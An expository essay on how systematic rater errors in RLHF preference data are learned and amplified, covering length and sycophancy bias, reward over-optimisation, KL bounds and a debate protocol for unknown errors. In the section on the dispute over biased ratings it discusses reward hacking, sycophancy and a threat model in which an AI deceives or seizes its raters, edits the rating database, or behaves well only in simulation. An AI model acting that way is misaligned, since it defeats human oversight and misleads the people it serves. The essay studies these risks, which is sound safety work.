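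The reward model therefore ranks A above B exactly when most raters would. Ties aside, it is wrong on every comparison where the noise rate η(x) is above one half and right on the rest. A learner that minimises disagreements with the labels ends up with the same ordering if its hypothesis class is rich enough, for the reason illustrated by Angluin and Laird's two-point counterexample.

A stronger bias affects more comparisons. Suppose differences in quality and length are independent and normally distributed. If the length term in the formula varies a tenth as much as the quality term, the learned ordering is wrong on about 3% of comparisons. This rises to 15% if it varies half as much, and to 25% if the two vary equally.

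Some shared habits do less harm. Raters may favour whichever response they see first, but engineers can show the responses in random order. Each response then benefits half the time, and raters still prefer the better one more than half the time. Engineers can't randomise length this way, because it is part of the response.

### A hundred and one raters

Suppose response A's true reward is 0.5 higher than response B's, B is longer by one unit, and raters add 1 to a response's reward for each unit of length. To the raters, B seems better by 0.5, so each rater has a σ(0.5), or 62%, chance of wrongly picking B.

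The next table shows how often a majority vote is wrong if the raters judge independently. For contrast, the last column gives this rate when each rater errs at random 38% of the time.

| Raters voting | Majority wrong, shared length bias | Majority wrong, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | under 1% |

Voting removes the random errors and makes the shared one nearly certain. Measuring how often raters agree wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of error, because two raters agree 53% of the time with either kind.

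Psychologists have documented questions that most people get wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a famous one about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. When asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, most people choose the second. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

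Horter and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors using test questions on 29 cognitive biases. Each comparison paired the correct answer with the answer the bias would suggest, and three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to score well under it. The language model's accuracy on the questions fell from 42.4% to 1.8%, far below the 25% it would have scored by matching the proportions in the labels.

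The result was 47.9% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, 1.8% with three biased labels for every correct one, and 1.8% again with five. We would expect this drop, followed by no further change, from a learner that follows the majority. Reinforcement learning also contributed to the drop, because it pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher.

### Length

Real raters tend to choose longer responses, but it is hard to show that they are wrong to do so. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI model produce legal work for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers preferred the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. That document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so a preference for length alone could have produced the same result.

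To test this, the team regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs. It had been shorter than the better document, and now it was longer by about the same number of words. When 12 of the lawyers judged these pairs again, their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If the intended quality levels still held, 56% of the new labels were wrong. But a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate a bias towards length from a real difference in quality. Their lawyers' labels could therefore fit either of the two cases described above.

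*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot responses in late 2023 for the PRISM dataset. It compared responses to the same prompt from the same rater, adjusting for which model wrote each response, where it appeared on the screen and 11 text features besides length. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average on a 100-point scale, the largest association of any feature measured. The difference was 1.84 points when both responses came from the same model, later in the conversation.

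At least part of this was a real preference. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. More participants asked for longer answers (24%) than for shorter ones (7%). But people also tended to perceive longer responses as more factual and informative, which would be a mistake whenever the extra text added no information.

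The length difference between chosen and rejected responses can be tiny in raw data. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. These averages can understate the effect of length if raters favour longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

Removing the entire effect of length on reward would discard some true preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues, who used two methods to weaken the link between reward and length. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

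### Flattery and confidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Newer evidence suggests a weaker and less uniform effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sampled three datasets of human preferences and used a language model to grade how strongly each response endorsed or challenged the user's claim. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

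| Type of claim | Helpful-harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the helpful-harmless data, raters preferred agreement much more strongly when the user was right and a good response should agree. Raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, showed almost no preference for agreement overall and slightly preferred responses that challenged invalid moral claims.

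The Chatbot Arena votes are worrying because, if the less agreeable response to an invalid moral claim was better, voters chose wrongly in at least 62% of the comparisons where the two responses differed in agreeableness. However, the responses usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the response that contains it. Chatbot Arena collects labels this way, but it also differs from the other datasets in many other ways.

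They also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

Average scores can rank responses differently from majority preference. Suppose nine of ten endorsing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses to it 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the nine score 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.60 below it. The endorsing responses therefore average 0.09 below the correction, even though nine of the ten usually beat it.

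Some biases in reward models don't come from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares four reward models with human judges on responses altered to show a particular feature. The models favoured agreeable responses about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements much more.

A model can also learn sycophancy from labels that don't favor it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for preference pairs in which 5.93% of the chosen responses and 6.41% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. The paper suggests that the signal is spread thinly across many pairs, so an audit that compared only rates of agreement would have missed it.

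Evidence about confident tone is more limited. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Hosking and colleagues that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

### Mistakes that raters can't see

A small bias can decide the outcome when raters can't see the real difference between two responses. In the earlier example, a fluent response has a subtle error that lowers its reward by 3. If no rater notices the error, but the response sounds slightly more confident than the other and raters add 0.2 for that, about 55% of them will choose it. A majority of 1,001 independent raters would then be wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same preference for confidence would do little harm if the raters saw the error.

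Raters may not find such errors even if they do research. In an experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people had seemed to oversee a model successfully. They suggest that participants did well partly by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Raters who did this would copy the model's mistakes into the labels on questions they couldn't answer themselves. In these experiments, people evaluated answers rather than choosing between two responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

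### Stress as a possible shared cause

Raters may also share a mistake because they share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper proposes a way to look for this effect but doesn't measure it. The evidence it cites for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent or abusive material, rather than from people who compare chatbot responses.

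Their numerical example assumes that stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing the more validating response by 15 percentage points for those labels. The overall chance then rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% shifts the learned reward gap by 0.12. The 3-point rise would reverse the majority only where 47–50% of unstressed raters would choose the validating response.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this shift from correlation between raters. The 3-point shift would remain even if every label were independent, and correlation would only make its size harder to estimate.

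The proposed audit would examine AI systems instead of raters. Researchers would give several models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and check whether the models were unusually validating in response to the distressing ones. Such a pattern could have many causes, including deliberate design. Testing whether raters' choices change as they view more distressing material would be more direct, but it would require records that AI companies and their contractors don't publish.

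### Errors that a student can copy

Experiments with AI models in place of human raters have tested how the pattern of errors matters when the error rate is fixed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models (students) on labels from weaker models (supervisors) to learn how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an appendix, they varied the kind of mistakes the supervisor made.

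Their simplest experiment used a dataset of science questions. A language model converted each question into a long list of numerical features, and both supervisor and student were linear classifiers trained on those features. The supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any of the supervisor's mistakes exactly. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of labels:

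- With the supervisor's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied many of the mistakes.
- With correct labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With random flips added to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly the accuracy of that supervisor. It had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's.

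The team then fine-tuned language models on several other datasets, again keeping the share of wrong labels fixed. They placed the errors at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples a strong model was least sure about, or on those it most confidently got right. The results varied widely with placement. The fine-tuned models learned the errors on the longest prompts very quickly, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

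In a final test, the team made the supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding them to every prompt. A student trained on correct labels is more accurate than the supervisor, and the team measured how much of that gap a student trained on the supervisor's labels closed. Ordinary training had closed about 20% of the gap on the original tasks, but it closed 0.2% when the prompts included the supervisor's answers.

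A theoretical paper from November 2026 gives an exact account of what a simple student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write a supervisor's labels as f + e, where f is the truth and e is the supervisor's error on each example. In their main case, the student outputs a weighted sum of its features and minimises squared error. We can then split e into a part the student can represent and a remainder uncorrelated with anything it can represent. The student's mean squared error is

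(error it would have with correct labels) + (mean square of the part of e it can represent).

The student learns all of the supervisors' shared mistake that it can represent, however many labels it has, and filters out the rest. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 when it can't represent the larger part of their mistakes and 6 when it can.

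They also prove a version of the two-world argument. If we add any function to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same. Comparing supervisors therefore reveals how their errors differ, but not the error they share.

These results cover squared loss and students whose output depends linearly on the labels, so the exact formula doesn't apply to ordinary reward models.

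### Why patterned errors survive

A counting argument shows why learners copy patterned errors more easily than random ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of 10,000 labels is wrong, and a learner has a million rules to choose from. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is a 99% chance that no rule predicts more than about 53% of the tosses, which is barely better than guessing. If raters instead always choose the longer response, the single rule "the longer response is better" predicts every label.

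A large neural network can memorise random errors, which the million rules can't. But a memorised error mostly affects only the comparison where it occurred, while a learned preference for longer responses affects every new comparison in which the lengths differ.

In Li and Cai's model, a student that couldn't represent length at all would not inherit a length bias. Removing length from its features might not be enough, because other features, such as the number of paragraphs, may correlate with it. If the remaining features predict 80% of the variation in length, the student inherits 80% of the squared error that the bias causes. A language model large enough to judge the quality of an answer can almost certainly tell whether the answer is long.

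Less capacity could make things worse, because a very small model might learn the bias toward length but not learn to recognise accuracy, which is harder. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. They warn that this may not hold for future models, because models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including people's mistakes.

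Early stopping helps if the model learns true preferences before it learns the raters' shared error. A linear model trained by gradient descent on squared loss learns each independent pattern in the data at its own speed. Suppose each training step removes 10% of the remaining error on one pattern and 1% on another. After 20 steps, the model has learned 88% of the faster pattern and 18% of the slower one. Stopping at that point limits the bias toward length if quality is the faster pattern, but if length is faster, the model has learned most of the bias and little about quality.

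Burns and colleagues found that students trained on a weaker model's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its mistakes. The copying began much sooner when the errors fell on the longest prompts. On their language tasks, stopping training at the best moment closed 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor. But they needed correct labels to find the best moment, and held-out labels from biased raters can't replace them.

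## Does a small labelling error stay small once a policy is optimised?

Under a PAC guarantee, a reward model will probably misorder at most a fraction ε of new comparisons from D, the distribution that supplied the training data. Optimising a policy makes high-scoring responses more common, including any that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. An error that was rare in the training data may therefore be common in the policy's output.

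### A bound on how far errors can spread

Suppose the reward model is wrong about a set B of responses, and the starting policy π₀ produces a response from B with probability at most ε. If the optimised policy π makes no response more than C times as likely as before, then, summing over the responses y in B,

π(B) = Σ π(y) ≤ C · Σ π₀(y) ≤ Cε.

With C = 10, a set that made up 0.1% of responses can grow to at most 1%, provided the prompts stay the same.

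The PAC error ε is the fraction of comparisons drawn from D that the reward model misorders, and this fraction can grow when optimisation changes the policy. Suppose D consists of pairs of responses from the starting policy, and the new policy makes any response at most C times as likely as the starting policy did. The reward model then misorders at most Cε of pairs with one response from each policy, and at most C²ε of pairs with both responses from the new policy. If C is 10, an error of 0.1% could become 10% in the second case.

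For best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, C is at most n. A response can win only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. The bound is nearly exact for small n if the reward model ranks some rare responses above all others. If these make up 1% of responses, the system returns one of them with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the candidates include at least one.

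| Candidates (n) | Chance of returning an overrated response | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 100% |

If those overrated responses are actually the worst ones, the reward model misorders a random pair only when exactly one response is overrated, which happens about 2% of the time. The model is then 98% accurate on D, yet 63% of the time, the response it scores highest out of 100 is one of those worst responses.

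The direction of the error matters a great deal. If the reward model had instead ranked the best 1% of responses last, it would also misorder 2% of pairs, so its PAC error would be the same. But best-of-100 selection would then return the best sampled response from the other 99%, which would usually be very good.

### Why some optimisation helps and more can hurt

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. The starting policy produces them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. For illustration, let the spurious score be 0 for the first two outputs and 1 for the third, which makes the rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The next table shows the best policy for several values of β, the weight of the KL penalty.

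| β | Share of the third output | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mainly moves probability from the second output to the first, which is an improvement. Stronger optimisation moves it to the third. The reward rises throughout, so anyone watching only the reward would see steady progress. Checking the reward on the starting policy's outputs wouldn't give much warning either, because the reward's correlation with acceptability on those outputs is 0.82.

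Researchers call this pattern over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Evidence of over-optimisation

The effect of model size on this problem depends on which model grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier work in which more capable agents often achieved higher scores but lower true reward when the reward was misspecified. But among models trained with DPO and similar methods, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. This may be because the policy in DPO also acts as the reward model, so a larger model may learn a better reward as well as become better at exploiting it.

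More labels make it safe to optimise further, but only slowly. Aouad and colleagues, whose simulated labels featured earlier, proved a limit on how much true reward a policy can gain when it learns from M comparisons and has a KL divergence of K from the starting policy. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

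where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1%, the second term is 6.4, so the limit stops rising once the KL divergence passes 6.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). By the usual formula for best-of-n selection, ln n − (n − 1)/n, that corresponds to about 1,600 candidates. Doubling the useful divergence to 12.8 nats would take about 180 million comparisons.

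The proof also describes a reward model that nobody could over-optimise. It scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels, so a response with little evidence behind it gets a score near the overall average. Any policy's expected score then equals its expected true reward, so raising the score also raises the true reward. But computing these scores requires a correct account of how the labels arose. If raters share a taste for length and the account leaves it out, long responses will score too high and over-optimisation becomes possible again.

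*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that select among finished responses. Over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Not every reported case holds up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* reported that RLHF taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* re-examined one of its experiments, in which a model answered questions about stories. The original team had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. A model can still learn to be persuasive on such examples, even though it can't learn to answer them correctly. With a newer model and a slightly more realistic setup, the reward hacking disappeared. Fixing further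 bugs reversed the original result, and RLHF greatly improved accuracy. Optimising a policy against a flawed reward may do little harm if giving better answers is an easier way to score well than exploiting the flaws.

Where raters can't judge correctness, that easier route may not exist. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research and learn from human approval, training will concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10% of a system's papers contain an obvious mistake and 10% contain a subtle one. If training removes all the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, fewer papers are wrong, but reviewers will miss every remaining mistake. Bowkis and colleagues add that other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, whereas a mistaken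 judgement that an AI system is safe could lead to its release before anyone finds the error.

The earliest evidence from language models came from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), which trained summarisation policies with KL penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, while people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the over-optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

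Gao and colleagues (2022) measured the same curve more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. The curve changed predictably with the size of the reward model, but less regularly with the size of the dataset.

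These two studies measure how far a reward model departs from whoever supplied the labels. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge the summaries, and Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as correct by definition. Neither design can detect a mistake that the raters share. If the raters were wrong to like long answers, the human ratings of a policy that exploited this would keep rising as its true quality fell.

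### What a penalty for drifting does and doesn't bound

Engineers usually limit over-optimisation with the KL penalty. This penalty limits an average, whereas the factor C in the simple bound is a maximum, so a policy with a small KL divergence can still make some responses far more likely. The table shows the smallest KL divergence, in nats, at which an overrated set of responses can reach a given share of the output.

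| Share after optimisation | Starting share of 1% | Starting share of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 6.21 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 13.82 |

A limit of 1 nat would keep the rarer set below 10% of responses, but a limit of 5 nats would allow every response to come from the more common set. The penalty therefore protects better against strange responses, such as random symbols, than against faults that are already common in the starting policy's responses. Flattery and padding are common in human writing, so a policy can produce much more of them with little penalty.

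In practice β usually sets the weight of a penalty on divergence and doesn't impose a fixed limit. If the reward model gives one set of responses the same high score and all other responses the same lower score, a set that starts at 1% of the output grows to half of it when the gap between the scores is 4.6β. A set that starts at one in a million needs a gap of 13.8β.

The KL divergence from the starting policy limits how far the average true reward can fall, provided extreme true rewards are rare enough under that policy. For example, if they are normally distributed there with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can change the average by at most σ√(2K). At 2 nats, the average can fall or rise by at most two standard deviations.

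Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Suppose the original policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t². A new policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses, it gains at least as much with a divergence of 0.0013 nats. By producing even larger errors even less often, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no divergence, while true quality is no better than before. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t) instead, both strategies require a divergence of about 10 nats.

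Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the policy's true quality rise without limit. When they tested two open reward models, the reward distributions mostly looked light-tailed. In one test, a search for high-scoring text found a string so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026.

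Errors that raters share probably break the independence condition, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't seem to hold in practice. For example, padding a weak argument lowers a response's quality and also raises its score. Light tails would still make such errors hard to exploit at extreme levels, but they wouldn't guarantee that optimisation improves true quality.

### The dispute over biased ratings

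In his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best explanation of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, and a system that learns the ratings faithfully will give high scores to the cases that fool people. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised such ratings would be lethal. He gives a mechanism in another item on the list, where he argues that a sufficiently capable system could earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing its raters.

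In the 2023 dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the researcher Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that it needn't be, because an approximation is safe to optimise if it is roughly accurate everywhere. He thinks human ratings fail this condition because they are very far from what people want in many situations.

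If every score is within c of the true reward, the top-scoring response is at most 2c worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. If only 99% of the scores are that close, this limit doesn't hold, as the best-of-100 example showed.

Some systems don't need a reward model that is accurate everywhere. If a policy stays close to its starting point, the reward model needs to be accurate only on responses the policy might produce. Wentworth also allows larger errors on responses that the reward model scores low and people consider bad. A commenter on the dialogue adds that even unbounded errors can be harmless if they have light tails and are independent of quality. Another replies that when a reward is badly misspecified, the error depends on the true reward, so it is wrong to start by assuming independence.

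Wentworth expects a capable AI system to develop one concept of what people want and another of the process that produces ratings. Where the two conflict in training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training favours the second concept. After release, such a system might force raters to press the approval button, or it might alter the database that stores their answers.

Tyre doubts several of these steps. Training would punish a system that tried to seize its raters in a simulation, and the system might learn a simple rule against hurting people long before it could model the rating process. Wentworth replies that a system with a detailed model of its training could tell simulated raters from real ones, and behave well only in the simulation. Tyre finds the argument plausible but not convincing, and notes that in the hopeful case the system has to generalise just far enough, from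 "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't violate people's bodily autonomy", but not all the way to "do whatever the raters would approve".

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents a similar argument as a play. Simplicia, the more optimistic of its two characters, points out that neural networks can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't also cause only a small loss of performance. Doomimir, the pessimist, has already argued that raters' mistakes push training towards gaming the rating process. Simplicia finds that plausible as philosophy but doesn't know how to reconcile it with the experiments. In a comment below the play, Davis says he doesn't yet properly understand Yudkowsky's point about rater errors.

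### Does the evidence about random noise transfer?

The digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues worked because the correct label remained the most common one. When the team made one wrong label as common as the correct one, accuracy fell to about half. Simplicia's evidence therefore doesn't cover comparisons where most raters prefer the worse response.

But Yudkowsky's description of rater errors doesn't guarantee it either. Suppose raters choose the longer response 40% of the time when it is worse, and always choose it when it is better. Their errors are regular, predictable and easy to describe, yet most labels on every kind of comparison are correct. Regular errors reverse the learned order only where they outnumber correct judgements. The evidence on length and flattery in the previous section suggests that they do on some comparisons, but it doesn't show how many.

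The digit experiments differ from RLHF in a second way. Rolnick and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary images, and nobody searched for images the networks would misread. The equivalent test for a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which optimisation can make irrelevant. Suppose a digit classifier gave its highest "seven" scores to a strange 1% of images that weren't sevens. Its test accuracy would still look excellent, but someone who used it to pick the best seven out of 100 random images would get one of the strange ones 63% of the time.

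So the harm from biased ratings can be far out of proportion to the share of labels they affect. The amount of harm depends on what the overrated responses are like, which neither PAC error nor a noise rate measures. If raters favoured length, for example, a policy fully optimised for that preference would produce extremely long answers, which would be useless but not life-threatening.

Yudkowsky's conclusion requires a system that can do something far worse than write bad answers, and a reward that favours doing it. Seizing the raters is not among the responses in a preference dataset, so the PAC guarantee does not cover how the reward model would score it, even if every label is correct. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the reward model and the policy generalise. Wentworth himself notes that Yudkowsky's claim is conditional. It is about what would happen if a system optimised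 hard for ratings, and leaves open whether training on ratings would produce such a system.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which supports Simplicia's view, but when the mistakes were easy to predict, students copied nearly all of them. Simplicia also mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Placing the coin elsewhere in about 2% of training episodes was enough to correct this. Doomimir answers that developers of a dangerous system would have to foresee the failure. To correct rater errors, they would also need to know the right answer where raters are wrong.

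### Assuming errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, propose designing for a small number of systematic errors without knowing where they are. They consider debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue about a question and a human judges the argument. A full investigation of a hard question might require an enormous number of human judgements, but the two sides direct attention to the few on which they disagree.

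They describe the investigation as a computer program M that can ask a human, H, questions. H's answer to each question is drawn from a probability distribution, because people are inconsistent. The simplest safety claim is that M is safe when it relies on H. This is hard to achieve because M must repeat questions often enough to average out random errors, and must find different questions to ask where people are systematically wrong.

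A more practical starting point is a program N that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones. Hilton and Irving then add an assumption:

H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Nobody needs to know which questions have errors, and errors in known places can be handled separately. The task is to turn N into a procedure that is safe whenever the assumption holds, either by changing the rules of debate or by building a more robust program and keeping the old rules. The assumption corresponds to the agnostic setting in learning theory, where a small share of labels is wrong in an unknown pattern.

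Their solution lets one debater choose the errors. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may pick a set of questions to reject, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any answer. The only restriction is that the set contains at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any ε-fraction of errors. Suppose ε is 1% and she has three separate arguments, each resting on a different kind of question that makes up 0.5% of μ. Bob can reject two kinds but not all three, so one argument survives. If each kind made up only 0.1%, he could reject all three and Alice would lose, even if the human would have answered every question correctly.

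The choice of μ matters for the same reason that D matters in RLHF. Hilton and Irving distinguish two candidates for μ, the natural distribution of questions people normally face and the induced distribution of questions trained debaters end up asking. People could be right about 99.9% of natural questions while skilled debaters steer nearly every debate into the other 0.1%. The bound at the start of this section guarantees an error rate below Cε only if debate makes no question more than C times as common.

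Developers can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, they still have to assume that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

The protocol has a practical difficulty too, because a list of all the questions Bob rejects would be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving's remedy is to save a copy of Bob, whom they call Cliff, after the debate's question is known but before the argument begins:

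1. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question. He returns to his saved state after each answer, so earlier questions can't influence later ones.
2. The organisers draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
3. Alice and Bob debate, knowing how Cliff will respond. Bob can replace the human's answer only to questions that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has to work out his whole strategy before he sees how the debate develops, which could be very hard. Hilton and Irving considered building up the set of rejected questions as the debate proceeds, but they don't know how to divide the allowance between branches of an argument, because different branches can rely on the same questions. They also leave open the case where the debaters have limited computing power, in which Bob could reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently.

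A commenter on the proposal asked how to check ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known correct answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams with more time. This could reveal some errors, provided we know μ, but it would miss any mistake that the experts share. Another reply was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the system can guard against while still making useful progress, but people may actually be wrong more often than that.

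The same commenter worried that tolerating errors could make hard questions impossible to settle. Suppose the human is replaced with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. Alice could then win only if she could prove her case without help. Questions about a new and unusual AI system might be just as rare under a natural distribution, and a larger ε would make it easier for Bob to reject them all.

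## What extra information would let a learner correct systematic errors?

If raters prefer long answers, their labels look the same whether that preference is an error or reflects what people want. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases. Engineers could check some labels against trusted answers, compare raters with one another, assume a particular model of human error, or help raters judge better. Each approach requires an assumption that engineers can't confirm from the original labels.

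### Trusted labels

In the earlier pair of responses, A's quality is higher by 0.5, B is longer by one unit, and ordinary raters pick B 62% of the time. Unbiased judges, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, would pick A 62% of the time if length merely misleads ordinary raters, but B 62% of the time if people value length as much as the ordinary labels suggest. With 101 independent labels from such judges on comparisons like this one, the majority would favour the wrong explanation less than 1% of the time.

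Trusted labels also show how many of the ordinary ones are wrong. If an expert checks n labels chosen at random and a fraction p of all labels are wrong, the estimated error rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use the same relation to work out how many checks give a standard error of τ:

n = p(1 − p)/τ².

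A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so estimating an error rate to within 2 percentage points requires a standard error τ of 0.02/1.96, or about 0.0102. If the error rate is 10%, that takes about 860 checks.

| True error rate | Checks for ±5 points | Checks for ±2 points | Checks for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 860 | 3,460 |
| 25% | 290 | 1,800 | 7,200 |
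| 40% | 370 | 2,300 | 9,220 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 860 checks work about as well for 20 million labels as for 20,000. The formula requires a rough guess at p. Hoeffding's inequality works without one, but it requires about 4,600 checks to estimate p to within 2 percentage points.

The same checks can reveal a bias if we compare error rates between groups of labels instead of computing only an overall rate. Suppose half of the 860 checked labels favoured the longer response and half the shorter, and the expert finds errors in 15% of the labels favouring longer responses and 5% of those favouring shorter ones. The gap is 10 percentage points, give or take 4. Random flips would give roughly equal error rates in the two groups, provided longer and shorter responses are better equally often.

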